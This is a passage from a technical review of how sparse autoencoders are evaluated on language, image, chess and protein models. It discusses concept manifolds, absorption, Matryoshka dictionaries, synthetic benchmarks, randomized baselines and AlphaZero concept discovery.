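The examples so far treat each feature as a single direction that is present or absent. Some concepts instead occupy a curve or surface, called a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the days of the week lie on a loop. Temperatures, years and colors also form smooth shapes, in which nearby points have similar meanings. When the researchers moved an activation from one value's average position toward another's, the model's output also changed smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does.

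A dictionary can represent such a shape with a few latents that span the whole space containing the loop, so that the same latents fire for every day and only their proportions change. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. The dictionary can also tile the loop with latents that each respond to one stretch of it. The shape is shattered if the stretches hardly overlap, and diluted if many redundant latents overlap.

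This makes single-latent tests hard to interpret. In a dictionary that captured the loop compactly, no latent would fire only for Wednesday, even though the code as a whole would identify the day exactly. A dictionary that split the loop into separate latents for each day could have a perfect latent for Wednesday but none for "day of the week". A labeled concept's result would therefore depend on whether the person who chose it had named one point on the loop or the whole loop.

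Bhalla and colleagues examined dictionaries of five designs, keeping only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance in the activations. They added latents one at a time and measured how well each group reconstructed a shape. On average, the reconstruction kept improving until the group had many more latents than the shape has dimensions, so these dictionaries had diluted the shapes. Most of the dictionaries represented calendar years with some latents for the last digit, which fired on one year in every ten, and others for the decade.

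They argue that many earlier negative results reflect this mismatch. Two training runs can tile the same shape differently, which would make dictionaries look unstable. Steering with one latent pushes the activation off the shape, and a description of one latent cannot convey the whole shape. These are plausible reasons for some of the poor steering and descriptions that Wu and colleagues found, but how much they explain depends on how many of the tested concepts have such shapes. Days and years do, but we don't know whether harmful intent does. Tiling also can't explain why probes on the full reconstruction lost accuracy on unfamiliar harmful prompts, because tiling preserves the shape, and the reconstruction was missing information the probes needed.

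### A linear probe faces the same limit

Geometry can also prevent any single latent from matching a concept perfectly. In the simplest design, a latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a latent can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary can, and that requiring several latents to fire together can enclose a convex region. In a two-dimensional test with synthetic clusters, the best single latent identified a cluster surrounded by others with an F1 of 0.405, while seven latents reached 0.887. TopK latents can respond to more complicated regions, because each fires only if it is among the k most strongly activated.

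But a linear probe, like a latent, draws one flat boundary. If a probe identifies a concept perfectly, some possible latent could too, and the question is why training didn't produce it. Shape in this strict sense therefore can't explain the cases that count most against dictionaries, where a linear probe succeeds and the latents fail.

Zhang and colleagues found such a gap on Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes. A linear classifier on the image model's activations reached an F1 of about 0.998, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 with TopK and 0.752 with the simplest design. The comparison favors the classifier, which fitted a weight to every dimension using labels and was scored on the same images, while the combinations used a handful of latents without adjustable weights. The difference therefore doesn't measure how much information the dictionary lost,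 but it does show that information can be very easy to reach in the original activations and much harder to reach through the latents.

They also trained dictionaries without any pictures of one class, the tench (a kind of fish). This comes closer to testing an unknown concept, at least in the sense that the dictionary's training data lacked it. When the training data included tench, a single TopK latent detected the class with an F1 of 0.98. Without those pictures, the best combination of latents still reached 0.80. For the simplest design, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74 (precision 0.94, recall 0.61). Latents learned from other classes could evidently identify a large share of the tench pictures.

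However, the researchers used labeled tench pictures to choose the latents. Someone without labels would have had no reason to pick that combination, so the result is better evidence that latents can jointly recover a known concept than that they can help someone discover an unknown one. Tench was also the easiest class to separate linearly, and although the dictionary was trained without tench examples, the image model may have been trained with them. Results might be considerably worse for a less distinctive class.

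### Concepts spread over many latents

A similar dispersion occurs in text. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with four known properties: active or passive voice, past or present tense, sentiment and subject area. They tested dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and for Pythia-70M, a very small model. Most latents were informative about only one of the properties, but each property was spread over many latents. The performance of sparse probes generally leveled off at about 10 latents. Ordinary probes performed substantially better until two properties were almost perfectly correlated in the training data.

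Public dictionaries trained on ordinary text did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences, so the narrow data is unlikely to explain the spread. Mueller and colleagues interpret the spread as feature splitting, although the models may have several features for each property. These properties are very broad, and every sentence has a value for each, so the result is good evidence that broad categories tend to lack a single latent but little evidence about specific ones.

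A latent that predicted only one property did not necessarily control only that property. When the researchers steered with the best latent for one property, others often changed too. A concept can therefore look well separated in a detection test and still be entangled with others in the model's behavior.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

The leading attempt to reduce absorption is named after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, for instance the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144 and so on up to 65,536. Each must reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. With a sparsity penalty, the loss is

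$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big( \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \le m} |z_i| \Big)$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. General concepts tend to go into the smallest dictionary, because they help with the most inputs.

An inner dictionary containing only the "starts with S" latent from the earlier example shows why this discourages absorption. On "short", the inner reconstruction is $(1-\delta)f_1$, with a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$. Absorption now increases the inner reconstruction error, and if nothing else about the latents changes, the total loss is smallest at $\delta = \lambda$ instead of $\delta = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the general latent fires on "short" at 90 percent of its normal strength.

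Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka dictionary, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar dictionary. Both were trained on Gemma 2 2B and had 65,536 latents, with 40 active on average. The Matryoshka dictionary needed one latent per letter instead of three, but it explained slightly less of the variance (70 percent instead of 72) and took about 50 percent longer to train. Most other benchmark scores held steady or improved in larger Matryoshka dictionaries, while those of other designs often got worse with size.

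But each inner dictionary is small, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss so that the two distortions would partly cancel. When each level had about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one, the result did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka dictionaries on several tests, including sparse probing. They do not expect any single setting to cancel both problems for every concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested structure doesn't ensure that separate training runs find the same useful latents. Bhalla and colleagues also included Matryoshka dictionaries among the five designs they studied, so the method has not obviously solved the problem of shapes.

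It is uncertain whether the gain extends to unknown concepts, because researchers still usually test absorption with first letters. *Tree SAE* (2026), a newer hierarchical design, uses them too. Nesting should help with any broad concept, named or not, that is common enough to be included in an inner dictionary. A rare abstraction might not be included, and the small loss in reconstruction could affect specific concepts that no test covers. Benchmarks made up mostly of broad categories would then overstate the overall improvement.

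### What researchers can measure without labels

Hedging is the easiest of these problems to measure without labels, since the test only requires adding latents and continuing to train. The test gives an average for the dictionary, though, and doesn't identify the affected concepts. Researchers can also compare the directions of latents. If many of them contain the same information, that is a sign that the dictionary has merged features.

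Hierarchy among latents can also be measured. Zhang and colleagues linked each latent to the smallest other latent that fired on at least 70 percent of the same tokens. When the broader latent fired on fewer than 1 percent of tokens, 70 percent of the links were true "is a kind of" relationships. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN were linked to one for news media. But 87 percent of the linked latents were linked to one that fired on more than 10 percent of tokens, and those links were almost never "is a kind of" relationships.

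Shapes can be partly recovered from the pattern in which latents fire. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates which latents fire together or exclude one another more than their individual frequencies and links to other latents would explain. From the resulting groups, they recovered the shapes for temperature, color and political bias without labels. They also found a shape they had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They warn that the method is unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of things, as many do.

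Absorption is harder to detect without labels, because measuring it requires knowing where the general concept is present. Zhang and colleagues closely reproduced the standard scores without a linear probe (a correlation of 0.975 across TopK dictionaries), but they still used the letter labels. In toy models, absorption leaves a mismatch between what a latent's encoder responds to and what its decoder adds. This mismatch might be a warning sign that doesn't require labels, although Chanin and colleagues caution that it can have other causes. The sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues comes closest to measuring recall for an unlabeled latent, but it relies on texts similar to those where the latent already fires, so it finds a case the latent misses only if one of those texts happens to include it. None of these methods can determine whether a concept with no latent is broad or specific,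 or what shape it has.

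## Experiments on synthetic features and randomized dictionaries

When researchers generate the activations themselves, they have a complete list of the features, including the ones a dictionary missed, so they can directly check the inference from labeled to unknown concepts. They treat some features as the labeled concepts, score a dictionary on those, and predict how it will do on the rest. They can then measure how it does on the rest, which they can't do with a real language model.

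Randomized dictionaries can be tested on real activations. Because parts of them are random, they have learned less than a fully trained dictionary, so their scores indicate how much of a trained dictionary's success on labeled concepts could be due to chance.

### How SynthSAEBench builds its data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave SynthSAEBench 16,384 features, each a direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. To generate an activation, their program decides which features are present, draws a strength $c_i$ for each, and adds the results to a constant vector $b$:

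$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

An average activation contains about 34 features. The most common feature appears in about 40 percent of activations and the rarest in about one in 2,000. The feature directions overlap, with an average cosine similarity of 0.15 between a feature and its closest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

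Two-thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees, in which each feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be present only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent never appear together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. The other 5,504 features are not part of any tree.

The recommended dictionaries have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because real dictionaries are probably also smaller than the set of features in the model. Common features are in the upper levels of the trees, so a dictionary that learned exactly the 4,096 most common ones would contain everything in the top three levels and 1,408 of the 8,192 features at the bottom. It would miss the other 6,784 bottom-level features and all the standalone ones. Many of the missing features are more specific as well as rarer, so results for them can't separate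 the effect of frequency from that of hierarchy.

Even the rarest of these features are common compared with features in real text. A feature that appears in one activation in 2,000 occurs about 100,000 times in the 200 million activations used for training. Dictionaries miss such features mainly because they are too small, whereas a dictionary trained on activations from real text may also miss features because its training data contains too few examples of them.

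Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score the dictionaries by mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and F1 score. To compute the MCC, they pair each latent with a different feature so that the directions match as closely as possible overall, then average the cosine similarities of the pairs. To compute the F1 score, they find the feature closest in direction to each latent and compare when the latent fires with when the feature is present.

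Neither score measures coverage of the whole list. A dictionary that reproduced the 4,096 most common features perfectly would have an MCC of 1 but contain only a quarter of the features.

The best dictionaries, which used the Matryoshka design, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. Every feature in this data is a single direction, so a mismatch between human categories and the model's features can't explain the gap.

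If each label corresponds to exactly one feature, a dictionary whose latents fired exactly when their features were present would have an F1 of 1 and beat the linear probe. Overlap between directions probably prevents a simple encoder from reaching that score, and the probe's F1 of 0.974 is a rough estimate of the best such an encoder could do. The best dictionary scores about 0.12 below 1, and only about 0.03 of that gap seems unavoidable. This split is approximate because one average is over latents and the other is over features.

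### Probe tasks inside and outside a dictionary's reach

In May 2026, Chanin used this data to audit the tests that researchers run on real dictionaries. He trained 35 dictionaries (five designs at seven sparsity levels each) and tested them on 92 yes-or-no tasks. Each task was to determine whether a particular feature, or a combination of two or three, was present. The combinations stand in for human categories that span several features, like "the letter L".

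Chanin called the 4,096 most common features "inside" the dictionary's reach and the rest "outside", on the assumption that a dictionary of that size learns roughly the most common ones. For each task, he trained a sparse probe on up to 1,024 activations, half of them positive, and tested it on up to 3,000 more. He then compared how the probes' accuracy and the MCC ranked the dictionaries. The rank correlations were:

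| What the probe had to detect | 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inside feature | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Combination of inside features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Combination of inside and outside features | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| One outside feature | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Combination of outside features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

Tests on known features can therefore rank dictionaries fairly well by how accurately they represent what they have learned. With 16 latents, combinations gave the best ranking, even when the dictionary couldn't represent one of the parts. A labeled concept evidently doesn't have to match a single feature to be useful for comparing dictionaries.

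The scores themselves are much less informative. With 16 latents, probes for single inside features were more than 99 percent accurate on almost every trained dictionary, while the MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Someone who saw only the accuracies would think the dictionaries were nearly perfect and nearly equal. The correlation drops to +0.49 in that column because the accuracies hardly vary.

Balanced test sets make high accuracy easier to reach. Suppose a feature is present in one activation in 100, and a classifier is right 99 percent of the time whether or not the feature is present. Among 10,000 ordinary activations, the classifier will detect the feature in 99 of the 100 that have it and in 99 that don't. Its balanced accuracy is 99 percent, but half of its detections are wrong. Many labeled datasets for language models also have equal numbers of positives and negatives, so a classifier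 can score high on them and still have the same problem.

A dictionary can also pass a test for a feature for which it has no latent. Suppose a parent feature is present in 2 percent of activations and one of its children in 0.1 percent, and the dictionary has a latent only for the parent. That latent fires on every case of the child and on about 1.9 percent of everything else, so it would score about 99 percent as a detector for the child on a balanced test with randomly chosen negatives. Similarly, a latent for London boroughs in general could pass a test for Camden if none of the negative examples mentioned another borough.

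### Why the audit does not settle the extrapolation

Chanin included the outside tasks as negative controls. He would have suspected a test that ranked dictionaries by quality using features they don't track. The near-zero correlation was therefore the result he wanted, not a failed attempt to extrapolate. It does show that dictionaries with more accurate latents were not reliably better at revealing the features they had no room for.

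To judge extrapolation, we need the correlation between dictionaries' inside and outside scores, which Chanin does not report and we can't calculate from the table. With one latent, the correlation with the MCC is +0.70 for inside scores and +0.01 for outside scores. These figures are compatible with any correlation between inside and outside scores from about −0.71 to +0.72, so dictionaries that do well on the common features could tend to do either well or badly on the rare ones.

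The correlations with the F1 score are more worrying. For single outside features they were −0.35, −0.58 and −0.37 with 1, 4 and 16 latents. So dictionaries whose latents fired more accurately for their own features tended to reveal less about the missing ones. Sparsity may explain this, because in most designs the F1 score fell as more latents were allowed to fire, and the extra latents may have carried some information about missing features. If real dictionaries behave the same way, choosing the one that captures labeled concepts most cleanly could worsen joint recovery of other concepts.

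The pattern also depends on the data. With 16 latents, the correlation between outside scores and the MCC was +0.23 when Chanin included a perfect dictionary and several deliberately damaged ones. It rose to +0.73 when features occurred 1.5 times as often, and to +0.67 when their strengths varied more. He suggests that if an outside feature is common enough, a probe can detect it through latents for related features. These variations used only nine dictionaries each, four of them perfect or damaged, so the exact correlations are unreliable. They still show that the near-zero result doesn't always hold, but nobody knows which version is closest to a real model.

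Two other label-based tests in the standard benchmark did badly. One measures whether removing certain latents makes a biased probe less biased, and a perfect dictionary scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The other measures whether removing the latents for one category leaves similar categories intact. At the standard setting, scores on this second test had a correlation with the MCC of −0.03 for inside features and +0.42 for outside ones. When the tests removed 500 latents, real dictionaries scored worse on both as training went on. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

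He found the probing test with 113 datasets to be the most reliable. When he repeated it on the same dictionary with different random seeds, the scores varied by only about 0.2 percent, but such precision doesn't remove selection bias.

### Recovery when some features are rare

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested dictionaries on a simpler dataset with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features per activation. The dictionaries also had 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature, with about 20 active at a time. In one version of the dataset, every feature was equally common. In the other, feature frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

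| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

A dictionary could reconstruct the activations well without finding the features. With equal frequencies, BatchTopK had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features, yet the three weaker designs still explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. With uneven frequencies, they explained about 71 percent.

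When feature frequencies were uneven, all four designs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. We can therefore estimate the coverage that a biased sample of labeled features would have indicated. Suppose a dictionary recovered exactly the most common 8 percent of features, which account for about 55 percent of all occurrences under this frequency distribution. If people label features in proportion to how often they occur, the dictionary will recover about 55 percent of the labeled features, although its true coverage is 8 percent.

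If TopK recovered exactly the most common 43 percent, the same labeling rule would give it a score of about 99 percent. By the ratio formula for selection bias, people would be about 14 times as likely to label a captured feature as a missed one in the first case, and about 92 times as likely in the second. A correction that worked for one dictionary would therefore be badly wrong for the other, even though the features and the labeling rule are the same. The ranking would not change, since TopK scores higher on both the labeled features and the full list.

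With equal frequencies, labeling by frequency would cause no bias at all.

The dictionaries had enough latents for every feature, so lack of room doesn't explain why they missed the rare ones. The slow learning of rare features that Vafaii and colleagues analyzed is a more likely cause. But frequency can't explain why three designs failed when all features were equally common. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule, which fixes the number of active latents on every input instead of controlling only the average.

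They also argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. This is doubtful because their data is unusually crowded in one respect, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, compared with 34 in 768 in SynthSAEBench. If feature directions are random, a typical feature's similarity to its nearest neighbor is about 0.36 in their data and 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Real features might therefore be easier to tell apart than theirs.

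When the same researchers trained the four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK again did best and Matryoshka did worst. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. On the same data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka to be the best of their five designs, ahead of BatchTopK and JumpReLU. However, they did not include plain TopK, they used a slightly different measure, and they added a training loss term that revives unused latents in the inner dictionaries. Even with these differences, the reversal suggests that the low recovery rates depend a good deal on how the dictionaries were trained, so we shouldn't treat 7 to 9 percent as typical of these designs.

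### Randomized dictionaries on real activations

The second half of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, where the true features are unknown. It compares ordinary dictionaries with three kinds whose training was restricted. The first kind has fixed random directions for its latents and a trained encoder. The second has fixed random encoder weights and trained directions. In the third, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

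They scored all of them with sparse probes on five kinds of labeled concepts. They also tested causal editing, in which the experimenter changes some latents to alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts alone. For BatchTopK dictionaries of about 74,000 latents at a middle layer of Gemma, the averages over three training runs were:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe accuracy, 1 latent | Probe accuracy, 5 latents | Causal editing |
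|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random directions, trained encoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder, trained directions | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing would give a probe accuracy of 0.5, so with one latent, random directions achieved almost nine-tenths of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing. A score of 0.72 on labeled concepts is, by itself, very weak evidence that a dictionary has learned the right directions.

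The claim that these baselines "match" trained dictionaries is too strong, though. No single baseline matches them on every measure. The one with the best probing score is well behind on causal editing, and the one that equals the trained dictionary on editing is worse at probing. The difference between 0.72 and 0.69 is not statistically reliable, but three runs of a noisy test could easily miss a real difference. Chanin found that on the same kind of test, two dictionaries scored once each must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be trustworthy. At a later layer of Gemma, trained dictionaries led the best baseline more clearly, by 0.81 to 0.76 with one latent and 0.90 to 0.83 with five. They were reliably better in 21 of 30 single-latent comparisons across layers, models and designs.

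The baselines are also less random than they sound. The random directions in the table were drawn from a distribution fitted to real activations, so they tended toward the parts of the space where activations vary most, and the trained encoder had learned when each latent should fire. A direction that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this constraint leaves room to learn a lot. The researchers correctly calculate that a random starting point has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with a given feature, but a direction could still come to partly match a feature during training.

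In a stricter control, Chanin randomized all the weights of a public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and adjusted the threshold so that the usual number of latents fired. The accuracy of probes using five latents fell from 0.88 to 0.75 on the 113-dataset test. Training clearly helps, but even a fully random dictionary does far better than guessing, because its latents still depend on the activation and the probe uses labels to pick the most helpful ones.

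He also shuffled the trained latents' directions, so that each latent fired as before but contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The probing score did not change, since probes depend only on when latents fire, but the causal editing score fell from about 0.70 to 0.29. A good probing score is therefore not evidence that the dictionary meets a criterion based on directions.

Given these results, failures on labeled concepts are more trustworthy as measurements than successes are. A success may be a chance match that nobody could have found without the labels. A failure means that even the best-fitting latent was inadequate, and chance matches can only have made failure less likely. Failures on labeled concepts may still be unrepresentative of unknown concepts.

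Automatic descriptions don't solve the problem. A language model using them to predict where latents would fire was right 90 percent of the time for trained BatchTopK latents and 88 percent for latents kept near their random initial values. Even the randomized dictionaries contained understandable latents, including one for expressions about future events and deadlines. Such a latent may still pick out a real pattern in the text, which is enough for some kinds of discovery, but it is weak evidence that the model being studied uses the pattern as a feature.

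### Chance matches increase with dictionary size

If a larger dictionary scores better on labeled concepts, some of the improvement may come from having more latents to choose from. If the latents' scores for a concept were random draws from a bell curve, the best of 100 latents would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* measures this effect for two image models, using human annotations of birds and everyday scenes. For each annotated concept, the researchers picked up to three latents, each chosen to cover cases that the earlier ones missed. They then compared the images on which any of these latents fired with the images labeled with that concept. The pattern described earlier, in which larger untrained dictionaries scored higher, occurred with both models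 and both sets of images.

The researchers therefore subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size. After this correction, trained dictionaries still clearly outperform untrained ones, but larger dictionaries are no longer always better. On the bird annotations with one image model, Matryoshka peaked at 256 latents and BatchTopK at 512, while TopK kept improving up to 2,048. Linear probes scored well above all of them.

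Subtraction can also correct too much when coverage is a simple yes or no for each concept. Suppose a dictionary has really learned a share $c$ of the labeled concepts, and would match a share $g$ of the others by chance. The measured coverage is then

$$q = c + (1 - c)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{q - g}{1 - g}$$

If a trained dictionary matches 70 percent of the concepts and an untrained one matches 40 percent, subtraction gives 30 percent, but the formula gives 50 percent. The formula assumes that both dictionaries are equally likely to match a concept by chance, which may not be true.

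A second test in the same study checks whether the matched latents respond to the concept itself. The researchers used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as a bird's breast pattern, or to remove one object from a scene. Filtering out bad edits left 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They measured whether the latents matched to the changed concept switched on or off as expected.

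Untrained dictionaries scored close to zero on this test, so it separates real matches from chance ones better than the annotations do. On the bird images, TopK dictionaries matched the annotations better as they grew, but their response to the edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Some of the additional matches were apparently with things that accompany the labeled attribute, not with the attribute itself. For example, a latent matched to "sports ball" in the scenes fired on tennis images generally, including one without a visible ball.

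These dictionaries are tiny compared with those for language models, so the size of the effect may well differ there. Chance matches depend on the number of labeled examples as well as the number of latents, because a random latent is less likely to fit a thousand examples than ten. They are especially likely in tests on rare concepts, which usually have few positive examples.

### What synthetic data assume

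Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound on difficulty. If a design fails when every feature is a single direction, as SAEs assume, they see little hope for it on real models. This is a good reason to take the failures seriously, but only if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other ways. The crowded 100-dimensional dataset shows how that condition can fail. In a real model, features that often occur together could also overlap less than random directions do, which would make them easier to separate.

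Success on synthetic data is harder to extrapolate, because the data leaves out much of what might cause failures. SynthSAEBench has no features shaped like loops or surfaces, and its trees of features are far more regular than the relationships between real concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how to set the number of features, their correlations or the depth of the hierarchy to match a real model. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", phenomena in real networks that nobody has thought to include. Synthetic tests therefore have a sampling problem too, since their features have only the properties that researchers knew to build in.

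TopK's success in the simple dataset may be a case of this. The researchers call it an artifact of the setup, because randomized versions of TopK came close to the trained version on Gemma's real activations, as with other designs. But according to the same study, the tests used on Gemma can't reliably distinguish a good dictionary from a partly random one. They might not have detected a real advantage, so it remains unclear whether TopK recovers more features in language models.

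The most useful test of whether labeled coverage extrapolates to unlabeled features would be a regression of one on the other across many dictionaries. The experimenter would mark some synthetic features as labeled, using a rule that imitates how people choose concepts, and compute each dictionary's coverage of the labeled and unlabeled features. If the points fell close to a rising line, researchers could use labeled coverage to rank dictionaries, and could use the slope and intercept to estimate unlabeled coverage from it. If the points were scattered, labeled coverage would not be a sound basis for either the ranking or the estimate.

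Neither Chanin's audit nor the random-baseline study reports this regression, though both generated most of the data it would need. It would also take little compute, since each of Chanin's 35 synthetic dictionaries trained in at most half an hour on one processor. Repeating the regression with labeling rules that favor common features, broad features, or features with few close neighbors would show which bias distorts the estimate most. Applying the correction to a real model would still require knowing which labeling rule best describes the concepts people have labeled.

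## Chess and protein models, where human labels are known to be incomplete

Synthetic data come with a complete list of features, but nobody had to decide which ones were worth naming. Chess and protein biology are closer to the situation with language models. People have named many concepts in both fields, but the lists have known gaps, and researchers have found ways to examine some of these gaps.

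### Scoring dictionaries against a game board

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two small language models trained to continue written lists of moves. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. Neither was given the board position, but linear probes can recover the position of nearly every piece from their activations. A program can work out the position from any list of moves, so the labels require no human annotation and are practically error-free. The researchers used such labels for 768 chess properties of the form "there is a white knight on f3" (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 Othello properties. They also added strategic chess properties, chosen from their own knowledge of the game and from earlier work on the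 chess program AlphaZero.

Their coverage score takes each property $g$ on a list $G$, finds the latent and firing threshold with the best F1 for it, and averages the results:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Here $\phi_{i,t}$ is 1 when latent $i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum value. The score is an average quality, not a share of concepts captured, so 0.5 could mean that half the properties have perfect latents or that all of them have mediocre ones. A second score, board reconstruction, measures joint recovery. It uses only latents that are at least 95 percent precise for some property, and predicts the property whenever any of them fires. The best scores for piece positions were:

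| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Dictionary | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Dictionary for an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The dictionary represents most of the board, but seldom with one latent per piece. Many latents respond to a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent is precise for each piece but misses positions where that piece appears without the rest of the configuration.

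The strategic properties varied much more. A separate comparison in the same paper gives these F1 scores, including a somewhat lower one for piece positions:

| Chess property | Linear probe | Best latent | Best latent, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| A given square is threatened | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
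| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| A given piece is on a given square | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Pins (a piece that can't move without exposing the king behind it) and forks (one piece attacking several) have the lowest scores, but they are weak evidence against the dictionary. The probe also does badly on them, so the model may not represent them linearly, or at all. "Player can give check" is clearer evidence against the dictionary. It scores 0.54, but the property holds in 35 percent of positions, so a latent that fired on every position would score about 0.52. The dictionary may therefore have learned almost nothing about it. Forks score lower, but their gain over the untrained model is much larger.

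### Where the chess list goes wrong

A list of concepts can also use the wrong terms. Chess players describe a position as white against black, but earlier probes on these models failed with those labels and worked only with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measured only on white's turns, where the two sets of labels match. If they had used "white" and "black" across both players' turns, a dictionary that had perfectly learned the model's "mine" and "yours" would have scored much worse.

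By inspecting latents, they also found one that identifies moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin, anywhere on the board, with precision above 0.95. Their list didn't include this concept, but it did include "pin", which had an F1 of 0.33. The two results are compatible because a latent with 95 percent precision that detects only a fifth of all pins has an F1 of 0.33. A dictionary can therefore fail on a listed concept but capture an unlisted, narrower one within it, as with the absorbed and split concepts in language models.

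It is unclear how well results from games carry over to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a study of another Othello model, found that far more latents fire at once than in language models. In some layers, nearly as many fire as the activation has dimensions. All 64 squares of the board matter on every move, so the board lacks the sparsity these dictionaries are designed for.

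### Concepts missing from human games

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside it for concepts that human players lack. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. They assumed that some concept explains the preference and, without using a sparse autoencoder, looked for a sparse vector that overlaps more with the activations along the preferred line than along the rejected ones.

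This produces many vectors, and most of them are useless or familiar. The first filter kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that seldom chose the same moves as the final version on positions exemplifying the concept. This student trained on some of those positions and was tested on others, and it had to improve more than it did from training on random positions. The filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

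The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and computed the main directions along which the activations vary in each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates.

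Four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. They solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Together, they gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 out of 52 afterward. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzles before and after were different, so practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the gain.

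The players' comments are at least as informative. In one position AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where a pawn could attack it, and then retreated to e3. The grandmaster had moved it straight to e3. The detour provokes a pawn move that weakens black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The researchers acknowledge that provoking a pawn move is an old idea, but they consider giving up the queen for a lasting positional advantage in such a line potentially new. The grandmaster called the bishop move clever and could explain it in ordinary chess terms, so the concept could be described even though it had no name.

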